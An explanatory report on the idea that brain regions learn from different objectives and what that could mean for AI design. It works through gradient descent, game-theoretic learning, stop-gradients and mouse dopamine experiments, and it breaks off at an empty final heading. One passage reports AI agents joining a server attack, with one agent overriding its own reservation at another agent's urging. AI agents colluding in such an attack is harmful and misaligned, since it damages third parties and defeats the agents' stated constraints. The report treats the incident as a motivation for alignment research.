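# Different objectives in different brain regions as a design principle for AI

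## The argument and the background it needs

The proposal to give different parts of an AI system different objectives comes from a hypothesis that regions of the brain learn from different training signals. One region might adjust its connections to predict what the eyes will see next, while another adjusts them to make movements more accurate. Some neuroscientists and AI safety researchers think that this division helps explain how people learn so much from so little experience, and that AI builders should copy it. By contrast, developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first train the whole network on one objective, predicting the next piece of a text.

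### How a system learns from an objective

A learning process adjusts a system's parameters, which are numbers inside the system, to reduce or increase a quantity called the objective. In an artificial neural network, most parameters are the strengths of connections between simple units. Their nearest counterparts in a brain are the strengths of its synapses. Researchers usually call an objective a loss or cost function when the aim is to reduce it.

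Suppose that a program estimates taxi fares by multiplying the distance by a single parameter, $w$. A ride of 2 km cost 6 euros, and $w$ currently stands at 1, so the program's estimate is 2 euros. If the loss $L$ is the squared error, $(2w - 6)^2$, it comes to 16. Gradient descent, the standard method of learning from a loss, starts from the derivative: how fast the loss changes as $w$ changes. At $w = 1$ the derivative is −16, which means that raising $w$ lowers the loss. The method then moves $w$ a small step against the derivative:

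$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{dL}{dw}$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.05, $w$ rises to 1.8, the estimate rises to 3.6 euros, and the loss falls to 5.76. Repeating this over many rides brings $w$ close to the value that fits them best.

A large network has billions of parameters, and it is hard to find the right direction to adjust each one. Changing one parameter at a time and checking whether the loss fell is very slow, as Marblestone, Wayne and Kording explain in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016). Backpropagation is faster, and it made modern networks practical. It computes the derivatives for the last layer of the network, uses those to compute the derivatives for the layer before it, and so on back to the first.

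This procedure is the same whatever the loss measures. If an engineer replaces the squared fare error with another quantity, the same arithmetic will move the parameters toward different values. The engineer can therefore change what a network learns without changing how it learns, and the argument about the brain depends heavily on that separation.

The taxi program uses supervised learning, in which somebody supplies the right answer for every example. In reinforcement learning, the system gets only a score for what it did. A robot arm reaching for a cup might receive 1 for touching the cup and 0 for missing it. A supervised signal would give the arm's controller the correct angle for each joint. A score of 0 doesn't show which joint was off, so the controller has to try variations and keep those that score better. For this reason, Marblestone and colleagues say in the preprint version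 of the paper, *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), that reinforcement learning is generally much less efficient than supervised learning.

Self-supervised learning needs neither answers nor scores from outside. The training procedure hides some of the data and measures how well the system predicts it from the rest. For example, a network might have to predict the sound of a plate hitting the floor from the video alone, and the original soundtrack provides the correct answer. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that the brain's senses could train one another this way. They mostly use the older and broader term "unsupervised learning", which covers any learning without labels or rewards.

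### Next-token prediction

Next-token prediction is self-supervised learning applied to text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Take the text "the cat sat", and treat each word as one token. Given "the cat", a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the true one:

$$L = -\log p(\text{sat} \mid \text{the cat})$$

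If the model gave "sat" a probability of 0.2, the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 1.61. At 0.9 it would be about 0.11, and at 0.01 about 4.61, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. The same three words contain an earlier prediction, "cat" after "the". If the model gave "cat" a probability of 0.05, the loss for that prediction is about 3.00. The two losses add up to 4.61, which is the negative logarithm of 0.05 × 0.2, the probability of the whole continuation. Researchers call this loss cross-entropy. Gradient descent lowers its average over a very large body of text.

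After this pretraining, developers post-train the model on example answers, human preferences or rewards that a program can check. Both stages usually update one shared network, so a language model is trained on several objectives in sequence rather than on a different objective in each part.

*Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) cautions that brains are unlikely to compute anything as explicit as a cross-entropy loss, and adds that the brain's many functions probably call for more than one objective.

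### The brain regions involved

The argument turns on a handful of structures:

- The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, mostly six layers deep, and does much of the work of perception, planning and language.
- The striatum is the main input station of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep under the cortex that help to select actions and to learn from reward.
- The cerebellum, at the back of the head, learns quickly to predict and correct movements.
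- The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature and helps to shape social behaviour.
- The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and runs breathing and many inborn reflexes.

One training signal in this system is well documented. Cells in the upper brainstem release the chemical messenger dopamine into the striatum, and many of them fire according to the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal received and the reward it expected. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, count the link between this signal and reinforcement learning among the most celebrated successes of computational neuroscience. It is much less clear how many other training signals the brain has and which regions they reach.

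### The hypotheses of 2016

Marblestone and colleagues put forward three hypotheses. The first is that the brain optimises cost functions, meaning that neurons in an area can change their properties, such as the strength of their synapses, to get better at whatever the cost function defines as their role. As support, they cite human movement, which is close to the mathematical optimum in some tasks. They also think the brain must have an efficient way to work out which of its many connections to change, but they leave open whether it approximates gradient descent.

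This report concerns their second hypothesis, that cost functions differ across brain areas and change over development. One area might reduce errors in movement, while another might reduce the surprise in a visual stimulus. An area could generate its own cost function or receive one from elsewhere. The cost function could also change with age, so that an infant's visual system learns simple contrasts first and faces a little later.

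The third hypothesis is that optimisation runs inside a pre-structured architecture, so learning starts with machinery that already fits the problem. Some areas have dense internal loops that suit short-term memory, and the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain, seems built to route information between other areas.

Marblestone and colleagues argue that evolution would produce many cost functions even though the senses supply a general learner with so much data. A generic unsupervised algorithm, however powerful, may not learn what an animal needs to know in the order the animal needs it. Some facts matter a great deal to an animal but are only weakly reflected in the statistics of what it sees. For example, the indigo bunting, a migratory songbird, learns the pattern of the constellations long before it leaves the nest and later uses it to navigate. There would be no particular reason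 for a learner that only modelled its visual input to prioritize the night sky at that age.

The worked example for humans is recognising hands. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman's 2012 computational model starts with a crude built-in detector for "mover" events, in which one thing sets another in motion. The mover is often a hand, so the detector can label likely hands in a video without human annotation, and those labels are used to train a second detector that recognises hands by their appearance. The model then uses a further rule of thumb, that faces tend to look towards hands, to train a predictor of where people are looking. Marblestone and colleagues point out that the second detector can outperform the crude one because it uses different cues, and several detectors with different cues can correct one another.

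They call such built-in heuristics bootstrap cost functions. These are meant to reduce the data needed to learn a particular thing, and evolution may need much less genetic information to specify a cost function than to specify the finished skill. The 2012 model shows that this kind of bootstrapping can work on video, but when the preprint appeared, psychologists were still investigating whether infants learn about hands this way.

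In their second hypothesis, Marblestone and colleagues suggest that areas of the cortex share an optimiser but differ in their cost functions as well as their input. This is easy to confuse with the view that every area runs the same learning algorithm on the same objective, such as reducing prediction error, and that the areas come out different only because they receive different input. Marblestone and colleagues give an evolutionary reason for their hypothesis, which is that an improvement to the shared optimiser would help the whole cortex, while a change to one area's cost function would help that area with its own problem. This is plausible, but both views predict that visual and auditory cortex will end up responding to different things, so observing this difference cannot decide between them.

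### The restatement of 2025

Marblestone, by then head of the research organisation Convergent Research, returned to the subject in a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He argued that AI researchers have neglected the choice of loss functions, preferring mathematically simple ones such as next-token prediction and cross-entropy. He said his personal hunch was that evolution may have built a lot of complexity into the brain's loss functions, with different ones for different areas switching on at different stages of development.

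In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he makes the same point more broadly. Modern AI research has three ingredients: architectures, learning rules and training signals. He says the field has largely mastered the first two, while training signals remain "deeply underexplored". He draws on the work of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who divides the brain into a part that learns and a mostly innate part that supplies its training signals.

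Patel added an argument based on the size of the genome, and Marblestone agreed. The genome holds far too little information to describe a trained brain, but a reward function can be as short as a line of code, and a thousand such lines would take up little room. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with the genome's limited size, but that isn't evidence that it is true. Patel asked how much of the genome the brain's innate wiring takes up, and Marblestone did not know.

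### Five premises

The case for carrying the arrangement over into AI needs five premises:

1. Brain regions learn from different signals.
2. The difference contributes to what the brain can do.
3. A single general objective would do worse, or would cost more data or computation to do as well.
4. Engineers can specify such objectives and combine them in one working system.
5. Doing so would make an AI's motives easier to set.

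The first four concern capability and efficiency, and the fifth concerns safety. Some could hold without the others. For example, brain regions might learn from different signals only because the brain lacks the wiring to carry one error signal everywhere. In that case, the difference would be a workaround that a computer running backpropagation doesn't need.

Recent history counts against the claim that a single objective does worse. In 2016, Marblestone and colleagues acknowledged that many of deep learning's most notable successes came from training whole systems on one task objective, though they expected the field to move towards several. By around 2020, as Marblestone recounts in Asterisk, many AI researchers had accepted what the computer scientist Rich Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that simple general methods with enormous computing power beat hand-crafted detail. Next-token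 prediction has since achieved a lot, but how far it can go, and how much data that would take, is still disputed.

An objective is in one respect the easiest part of a brain to copy. Mineault and colleagues observe that architectures and learning rules can depend strongly on the hardware, whereas a loss function specifies a goal without reference to neurons or chips. But the brain's loss functions are hard to identify. Researchers usually train artificial networks on candidate objectives and check which network's internal activity best predicts brain recordings. In one such comparison, networks trained to predict the next token and networks trained to translate German into English did equally well at predicting the brain responses of English speakers listening to podcasts. Mineault and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot reverse-engineer the brain's objectives. Engineers could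 write their own objectives, but those would lack the one advantage of evolved objectives, which is a long record of use in working animals.

The safety premise needs its own support, because a machine could learn faster from separate objectives without being any easier to control. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) summarises the proposal as reverse-engineering the core cost functions of the human brain and installing them in AI agents, with modifications if desired. In The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gives a recent version of the argument based on animals, in which a small set of wants keeps durable control over a much larger cognitive system. He starts from an incident in July 2026, when roughly 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One of the agents had written beforehand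 that they should not do unauthorised harm, but it went ahead after another agent urged it on. Zador says that a system knows an action is harmful if that fact is represented somewhere inside it, and cares if the fact changes what it does. The hope is that brain-like objectives would make AI systems care in this sense. Marblestone shares this hope, but warns in Asterisk that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain is steered might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence.

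## What it means for parts of a system to have different objectives

People who say that two parts of a brain or an AI system "have different objectives" may mean any of four things. A part can have its own structure, with its own parameters and limited connections to the rest. It can have a specialised function, a job that other parts don't do. It can receive its own teaching signal, the information that determines how its parameters change. Or it can have its own objective, the quantity that those changes improve. The 2016 hypothesis is about objectives in this last sense, and a part can have any of the other three without having its own objective.

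Mixture-of-experts language models have separate parts but one main objective. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Each expert has its own parameters, but training adjusts all of them to reduce the same next-token loss. Developers often add a small term to that loss so that the router spreads tokens evenly, and training then adjusts both the router and the experts to reduce the combined loss.

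Parts of a system can have different functions and receive different teaching signals while reducing the same loss. Suppose the taxi program has a second parameter, $c$, for the fixed charge at the start of a ride, so that its estimate for 2 km is $2w + c$. After many rides, $w$ will be close to the price per kilometre and $c$ close to the starting charge. The two parameters do different jobs, although both were learned by reducing one squared error. Their teaching signals also differ during learning. At $w = 1$ and $c = 0$, the derivative of the loss is −16 for $w$ and −8 for $c$.

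Marblestone and colleagues describe how brain areas could learn from different mistakes while serving the same cost function. If the shared goal were to detect something, circuits for basic features would learn from cases where the features were too poor for detection, attention circuits from cases where looking elsewhere would have helped, and memory circuits from cases where they had lost something that mattered. Finding that two regions receive different error signals is therefore not enough to show that they have different objectives.

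### A test for a single objective

With one objective $L$, every group of parameters $\theta_i$ follows the derivative of the same quantity, $\partial L/\partial \theta_i$.

An engineer who wants a system to do two things often combines two losses into a weighted sum, such as $L = 0.7 L_A + 0.3 L_B$. This is called scalarisation, and the sum is still one objective, because every parameter follows the derivative of the total. With separate objectives, each group follows its own loss:

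$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta \, \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \theta_i}$$

$L_i$ may depend on every parameter in the system, but learning reduces it by changing only the parameters in group $i$. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (2018) treats this arrangement as a game in which each player controls some of the parameters. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues point out in the paper that there is in general no reason to expect the combined updates to be the gradient of any single function.

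Sometimes they are, though, and calculus provides a test. Suppose that a system has two parameters, $a$, which follows $L_1$, and $b$, which follows $L_2$. A single loss $L$ that produced the same updates would need $\partial L/\partial a = \partial L_1/\partial a$ and $\partial L/\partial b = \partial L_2/\partial b$. For any smooth function, differentiating by $a$ and then by $b$ gives the same result as differentiating in the other order. So $L$ can exist only if

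$$\frac{\partial^2 L_1}{\partial b \, \partial a} = \frac{\partial^2 L_2}{\partial a \, \partial b}$$

The left side measures how much a change in $b$ alters the slope that $a$ follows, and the right side measures how much a change in $a$ alters the slope that $b$ follows. If the two are equal for all values of $a$ and $b$, a single loss exists.

Let $L_1 = ab$ and $L_2 = -ab$. The slope for $a$ is $b$, so the left side is 1. The slope for $b$ is $-a$, so the right side is −1, and no single loss reproduces the learning. Starting from $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ with very small steps, $b$ rises, which makes $a$ fall. The pair moves through (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), then returns to (1, 0). *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) uses this game as its minimal example and shows that $a^2 + b^2$ stays constant along the path. Gradient descent on a single loss could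 not follow this circle, because the loss would have to fall throughout and still return to its starting value.

A looser version of the test, which Balduzzi and colleagues take from earlier work in game theory, allows each loss to be multiplied by a positive constant first. Parts that follow one loss at different speeds then pass. For example, $ab$ and $3ab$ have mixed derivatives of 1 and 3, but the learning is descent on $3ab$ with a learning rate for $a$ that is a third of the rate for $b$. Losses with mixed derivatives of 1 and −1 still fail, because multiplying them by positive constants can't make the derivatives equal.

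The circling depends on whether moving one parameter changes the direction in which the other should go. Direct conflict between the two losses isn't enough to cause it. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of $L_1 = a^2 + b^2$ and $L_2 = -(a^2 + b^2)$, which are just as opposed. Both mixed derivatives are 0, and the single loss $a^2 - b^2$ produces exactly the same updates.

In the simplest case, $L_1$ depends only on $a$ and $L_2$ only on $b$. The mixed derivatives are then 0, and the single loss is $L_1 + L_2$. If a region for vision and a region for balance never influenced each other, it would be correct to say that they had separate objectives, but they would learn in exactly the same way from the sum of the two. The hypothesis that brain regions have different objectives has consequences for learning only because the regions are connected.

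### Adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, follow the pattern of $ab$ and $-ab$. A generator network produces images, and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise a score that measures how well it tells them apart, and adjusts the generator to lower the same score.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced GAN training to one parameter on each side. All the real data sit at 0, the generator always outputs the number $\theta$, and the discriminator multiplies its input by $\psi$. In the simplest variant, the score is $\psi\theta$. While $\theta$ is above 0, $\psi$ grows and pushes $\theta$ down. But $\psi$ is largest when $\theta$ reaches 0, so $\theta$ overshoots. The same happens in reverse below 0, so the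 two parameters keep circling the point where both are 0. If both update at once in steps of any fixed size, they spiral outwards. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) derives the same circling for a newer loss.

Mescheder and colleagues show that some penalties on the discriminator's gradient stop the circling and make training converge. In the small example, such a penalty turns the discriminator's loss into $-\psi\theta + \gamma\psi^2/2$, where $\gamma$ is a positive number. The mixed derivatives are still 1 and −1, so there is still no single loss, but the extra term damps the motion and both parameters spiral in to 0. Training on separate objectives can therefore converge even when no single objective is equivalent to them.

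Engineers also lose a convenient measure of progress when parts of a system have different objectives. With one objective, they can watch a single loss fall. But Letcher and colleagues note that the losses of a generator and a discriminator are not useful guides to the quality of the generated images.

Marblestone and colleagues propose a related test for brains. If learning minimises a cost function, then changes in a brain's synapses should look mostly like descent and only weakly like rotation. In 2016 nobody had developed this test, because monitoring large numbers of synapses was too difficult. A brain with several interacting objectives could also fail the test even though it has cost functions. In the adversarial example, each parameter follows its own cost function exactly, but their joint motion is pure rotation.

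### Blocking a gradient between parts

When one part of a network uses the output of another, backpropagation normally lets the later part's loss change the earlier part too. Engineers usually prevent this with an operation called stop-gradient. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) defines it as passing its input on unchanged when the network computes an output, but having a derivative of zero when the network learns. The later part can then use the earlier part's output without altering how the earlier part learns.

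Suppose an early part of a system has the parameter $a$ and the loss $(a - 1)^2$, and a later part has the parameter $b$ and the loss $(a - 3)^2 + (b - a)^2$. The later part's loss is lowest when $a$ and $b$ are both 3. Training both parts on the sum of the losses gives $a = b = 2$, where each loss is 1. If a stop-gradient keeps the later loss from changing $a$, then $a$ settles at 1 and so does $b$. The early loss is then 0 and the later loss is 4, so the total is 4 instead of 2. These updates don't follow the gradient of any single loss, because the mixed derivatives would have to be equal and they are 0 and −2. The parameters still converge without cycling.

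This separation protects the early part but disadvantages the later part, a tradeoff that may be worthwhile in robotics. A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Developers start with a model pretrained on images and text from the web, then add a smaller network, the action expert, which outputs precise movements. The action expert starts with random parameters, and its gradients can damage what the pretrained part has learned. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) block those gradients. The pretrained part learns by next-token prediction, on text and on movements coded as tokens. The action expert learns by flow matching, which trains it to turn random noise into a movement.

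*FineART* (2026), which uses the same technique for two-armed robots, derives that the block makes the gradient of the movement loss with respect to the pretrained part exactly zero, even though the action expert still reads that part's internal features. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists the technique among refinements that apply across the main families of these models.

Driess and colleagues compared their model with an otherwise identical one that lacked the block. The unblocked model had trouble following instructions when a robot had to put household items into a drawer in a setting absent from its training data. *LabVLA* (2026) reports similar damage in laboratory robots, whose pretrained part became worse at following language and at recognising rare instruments. But the unblocked model did well at clearing a table when Driess and colleagues trained it for a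 single type of robot. They also found that further training on web images and text could preserve instruction-following without the block, so blocking the gradient was one of several remedies for interference.

Whether blocking the gradient helps also depends on what else trains the protected part. When Driess and colleagues froze the pretrained part completely, the robot scored 0% on the drawer task, because web data hadn't taught that part the features the robot needed. They say blocking the gradient makes sense only if the pretrained part also learns to predict movements itself.

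Stop-gradients can hide several objectives inside one written formula. The system of van den Oord and colleagues compresses images with an encoder, which turns an image into vectors $z$. It replaces each vector with the nearest entry $e$ in a learned codebook, and a decoder rebuilds the image from those entries. If $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in the rebuilt image and sg is the stop-gradient, the training loss has this form:

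$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \lVert \text{sg}[z] - e \rVert^2 + \beta \, \lVert z - \text{sg}[e] \rVert^2$$

The first term trains the decoder and the encoder, the second trains only the codebook, and the third trains only the encoder. The second and third terms alone would give the codebook and the encoder the same objective, a squared distance that they reduce at different speeds. Their objectives differ because the encoder is also trained to reduce the error in the rebuilt image.

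### Cases that are harder to sort

Many networks have a shared trunk with several prediction heads, such as one that names the objects in a picture and one that estimates how far away they are. Each head is trained only on its own loss, but the trunk is trained on the sum of the two, so the whole network descends a single loss. This is called scalarisation, and the two tasks can interfere in the trunk. If an engineer blocked the gradient from the distance head into the trunk, the trunk would learn only from naming objects, and the network would have separate objectives.

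In actor-critic reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how good situations are. Training makes the critic's estimates more accurate and the actor's choices more rewarding, so the two have separate objectives if they have separate parameters. Each also affects what the other learns, since the actor's choices determine which situations the critic learns from, and the actor's learning rule uses the critic's estimates to determine which choices to reinforce. Some implementations put both in one network and add their losses, which gives the shared parameters a single objective.

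Post-training changes a language model's objective, but it doesn't give the model's parts different objectives, because the whole network is trained on the same objective at any given time. The parts would have different objectives if a developer froze the original network after pretraining and trained a new part on the post-training objective.

A brain could also combine a shared objective with local ones. Marblestone and colleagues suggest that slow optimisation of the whole brain might coexist with stronger optimisation within each area. For example, each area might minimise a shared loss plus a local loss of its own. If each local loss depended only on that area's synapses, the areas would together be minimising a single objective, the shared loss plus all the local losses. This would usually not hold if a local loss also depended on activity arriving from other areas, as most local losses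 in a brain probably would.

### One criterion outside, many objectives inside

Some disagreements about whether the brain has one objective or many arise because one side is describing evolution and the other is describing learning. Natural selection favours genomes whose carriers leave more descendants. Those genomes help to specify what each brain region learns to improve. The region's synapses then change to improve it during the animal's life, without receiving a signal of how each change affects reproductive success. Marblestone and colleagues compare the brain's structures and cost functions to hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose outside a network's ordinary training.

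Selection presumably favoured indigo buntings that learned the stars because birds that navigated well had more descendants. As a nestling learns, its knowledge of the night sky improves. A brain can therefore have many learning objectives even if selection has only one. Selection's objective doesn't determine how many the brain has, since selection could also have produced a brain with a single learning objective if that had worked well enough.

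Marblestone and colleagues also distinguish the cost functions that train particular circuits from value functions, which predict the total future reward an animal will receive. A person may want food, company and sleep because one reward system responds to all three, even if every brain region learns from the same objective. Regions that learn from different objectives could also all help an animal pursue a single reward.

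## Whether brain regions learn from different signals

In 1999, the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that the cerebellum specialises in supervised learning, the basal ganglia in reinforcement learning and the cortex in unsupervised learning. Each kind of learning depends on a different physical mechanism, so researchers can test whether brain regions learn from different signals by looking for these mechanisms.

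The cerebellum learns from an error signal that comes from the inferior olive, a group of cells in the brainstem. Suppose an animal hears a tone and then feels a puff of air in its eye. The puff makes cells in the olive fire, which changes the connections that carry information about the tone to the Purkinje cells, the main output neurons of the cerebellum's outer layer. After many repetitions, the animal blinks at the tone, before the puff arrives. *Consensus Paper* (Caligiore, Pezzulo and colleagues, 2016) describes models in which the trained cerebellum also inhibits the olive, so the error signal weakens as the blink improves.

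The basal ganglia learn from the reward prediction error that dopamine carries to the striatum. In this scheme, the cortex needs no error or reward signal. Its connections change by Hebbian learning, in which a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together.

Caligiore and colleagues, who include Doya, still use this division but treat the three structures as one connected system. Tracing studies in rats and monkeys found a path from the cerebellum to the striatum with a single relay in the thalamus, and there is evidence that the cerebellum's output affects how the striatum's synapses change. The division also sorts regions by how they learn rather than by what their learning improves. Two regions could both learn by reinforcement but from different rewards.

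### Two dopamine signals in the mouse striatum

The most detailed recent evidence for different signals comes from within the basal ganglia, where Doya's scheme has only one learning signal. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to choose between two water ports by sound. A mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a burst of short, overlapping tones. The water was on one side if most of the tones were low and on the other if most were high.

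A fluorescent sensor measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum as the mice learned. In the ventral striatum, at the bottom of the structure (7 mice), dopamine rose when the mouse got water and dipped when it didn't. In the tail, at the back (10 mice), the outcome had little effect on dopamine, which rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. The same rise occurred on trials without a sound and when mice turned while exploring an open arena.

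The tail's signal changed with learning, so it did not simply reflect movement. As the mice improved, the tail's response to the same movement shrank, while the ventral striatum's response to the sound fell at first and then grew. Changes in speed and turning angle explained little of the decline in the tail's response. That response was also smaller if the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. When Greenstreet and colleagues replaced one of the familiar sounds with white noise, the tail's response to the movement rose again and the ventral striatum's response to the cue fell. Unexpectedly large or missing rewards had no significant effect on the tail's response.

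This pattern fits an action prediction error. The two errors can be written side by side:

$$\delta_{\text{reward}} = r - \hat{r} \qquad \delta_{\text{action}} = a - \hat{a}$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\hat{r}$ the reward expected. For each possible action, $a$ is 1 if the mouse takes it and 0 if it doesn't, and $\hat{a}$ is how strongly the mouse's brain expected it. Suppose a mouse goes left after a low sound. If $\hat{a}$ for going left was 0.5, the error is 0.5. If the mouse has gone left many times before and $\hat{a}$ is 0.9, the error is only 0.1. Learning moves $\hat{a}$ towards $a$, which makes the mouse more likely to go left after the next low sound. Reward doesn't appear in the second formula, so an unrewarded action would become habitual as fast as a rewarded one.

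When Greenstreet and colleagues destroyed the tail in 11 mice before training, the mice learned the task more slowly than 10 controls and reached a lower peak performance. Destroying only the dopamine cells that supply the tail had similar effects. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in changing synapses impaired learning when given in the tail during training, but it did not affect the performance of mice that already knew the task.

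To test whether the signal causes learning, the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release on one side of the brain as mice made their choice, but only when the sound called for a movement to the opposite side. Stimulating the tail of the striatum gradually biased the mice towards that side over the session. It didn't affect the choice being made at that moment, so the bias looks like learning rather than a direct effect on movement. Stimulating the ventral striatum then had no significant effect. In a different task, where mice chose freely between ports, stimulating the ventral striatum drew them to the port paired with stimulation, but stimulating the tail didn't.

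Greenstreet and colleagues used simulated learners to show that action prediction errors alone can't teach a mouse where the water is. A learner that used only action prediction errors stayed at chance, because it began by choosing at random and then learned to repeat its random choices. One that used only reward prediction errors learned the task, and one that used both learned it faster. In the combined learner, only the reward system improved the choices at first. Once the learner was choosing the correct side fairly consistently, the action system strengthened the correct pairings of sound and movement.

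This conclusion rests mainly on the simulations, but an experiment with the mice supports it. Silencing neurons in the tail had no significant effect on choices early in training, and the effect began to grow consistently only once the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time. The second signal seems to speed up learning and make its results more stable, but the first is needed to learn which choices are worth repeating.

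One complication is that dopamine in the tail also responds to threats, which Greenstreet and colleagues saw in the same mice. Separate groups of dopamine cells might carry the two signals, but nobody yet knows how they work together. Another complication is that the researchers excluded eight mice meant for tail recordings because their signals responded to reward. They checked the position of the optical fibre in six of these mice, and it was outside the tail in all six. This makes a biased selection less likely. It also shows how small the region is, since the striatum just in front of the tail does respond to reward.

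### Learning in the visual cortex without reward

Doya's scheme implies that the cortex should learn about the world even without reward or punishment. Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, tested this in mice that ran on a ball through virtual corridors. The walls showed natural textures, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in the other. Some mice could get water in one of the two corridors, while others ran through both for a similar time but never got any. The researchers recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex and the visual areas around it.

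For each neuron, they measured how well its activity distinguished the corridors:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2)/2}$$

The measure $d'$ is the difference between the neuron's average responses in the two corridors, divided by the average of the two standard deviations. A neuron counted as selective if its $d'$ was at least 0.3 or at most −0.3.

After training, many more neurons were selective in the medial visual areas, those nearest the midline of the brain. The increase was similar in rewarded and unrewarded mice, but it didn't appear in mice that had seen only striped gratings. Zhong and colleagues also introduced a second leaf corridor, made from a different part of the same photograph and never rewarded. Medial neurons in both groups came to distinguish the two leaf corridors, although the distinction was useful only to the rewarded mice, which eventually stopped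 licking in the new corridor. Earlier researchers had usually attributed such changes to training on the task, because the changes accompanied better performance.

By contrast, in the anterior visual areas, towards the front, a group of neurons in trained mice only became active in the rewarded corridor and went quiet when the water arrived. Their activity began to rise several seconds before the first lick. When the second leaf corridor was new, their activity was higher on runs when the mouse licked than on runs when it didn't. Zhong and colleagues interpret this activity as a prediction of reward that might be used in learning the task.

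If the medial changes are useful, mice that already know the textures should learn a task about them faster. To test this, the researchers let 11 new mice run through textured corridors for 10 days without reward. Seven more ran past gratings, and five had no pretraining. All the mice then trained for five days with water as a reward in one textured corridor. The mice that had seen the textures generally learned much faster, while the other two groups couldn't tell the corridors apart on the first day they had to lick for water. By the fifth day, all three groups did well.

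This is good evidence that much of the visual cortex learns without reward. It is weaker evidence that the medial and anterior areas have different objectives, because only the rewarded mice had any water to predict. If every visual area learned to predict its own input, and the anterior areas happened to receive information about water, they would develop a reward prediction only in the rewarded mice, even though all the areas had the same objective. The experiment also doesn't identify the medial areas' objective. Predicting the next stretch of wall or compressing the images into fewer active cells could each produce selective neurons.

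### Regions that carry more than one signal

Outside its tail, the striatum is harder to divide into regions with one signal each. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine in the nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum) and the dorsomedial striatum, using 14 rats. The rats first heard pairs of sounds unrelated to food, with sound A always before B and C always before D.

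At first, every sound produced a burst of dopamine. All the bursts shrank with repetition, but those for B and D, which the rats could predict from the sound before, shrank faster and further. In a second group of rats, the researchers then reversed the order, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D immediately returned. In a third group, they swapped the second sounds, so that A led to D and C to B. The rats could still expect a second sound, but they heard the wrong one, and dopamine rose again, this time over several seconds. The signal therefore depended on which sound the rats expected.

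Costa and colleagues next paired B with food. At the same recording sites in the accumbens, dopamine now followed the classic pattern of a reward prediction error, with the response to food falling as the response to B rose. The pattern was weaker in the dorsomedial striatum. These recordings can't show that the errors about neutral sounds caused any learning, but the researchers cite earlier experiments in which switching dopamine cells on and off affected learning in a similar task. They conclude that dopamine may act as a general teaching signal. If so, an engineer copying the brain couldn't label the accumbens simply "reward".

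Other recordings show much the same dopamine signal in several brain regions. In *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (2024), Bernklau, Righetti and colleagues taught mice to lick one of two spouts depending on a sound, and changed the rule twice. They recorded dopamine in the ventral, dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum and found "strong similarities across striatal subregions". In all three, the response to a reward shrank as the mice improved, and dopamine dipped when a wrong choice brought no reward. However, the dorsomedial part responded mostly to the sound and the dorsolateral part mostly to the outcome.

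Bernklau and colleagues didn't record from the tail of the striatum, so their findings don't contradict those of Greenstreet and colleagues. Together, the two sets of results look more like a fairly uniform striatum with an exception at the back than a patchwork of unrelated signals. The smaller differences aren't settled either. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (Liebana, Laffere and colleagues, 2025) reports almost no response to reward in the dorsomedial striatum from the start of training, whereas Bernklau and colleagues found one there early in learning.

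Reward signals also appear in the cerebellum, which Doya's scheme assigns to supervised learning. In *The Cerebellum and Striatum in Reward Processing*, Popal, Quarmley and colleagues (2025) cite recordings from mice in which granule cells, which pass information to the Purkinje cells, responded to the delivery, omission and anticipation of reward. They also scanned the brains of 61 adolescents and young adults during a guessing game. In some rounds, participants picked which of two peers had liked their photograph, and in others, which had disliked it. Part of the cerebellum responded similarly to correct guesses in both kinds of round. The ventral striatum's responses differed more between the two, which fits its established role in processing reward.

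A region can receive reward signals without learning by reinforcement. For example, a circuit that predicts events needs information about food if food is one of those events. Popal and colleagues describe two theories of the cerebellum. In the first, it performs the same supervised computation everywhere and only the inputs differ. In the second, the same type of tissue can run different learning algorithms in different places. The granule cell recordings are compatible with both theories, because granule cells supply the cerebellum's input. Recordings of the teaching signal from the olive would help more in deciding between them.

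### From a recorded signal to an objective

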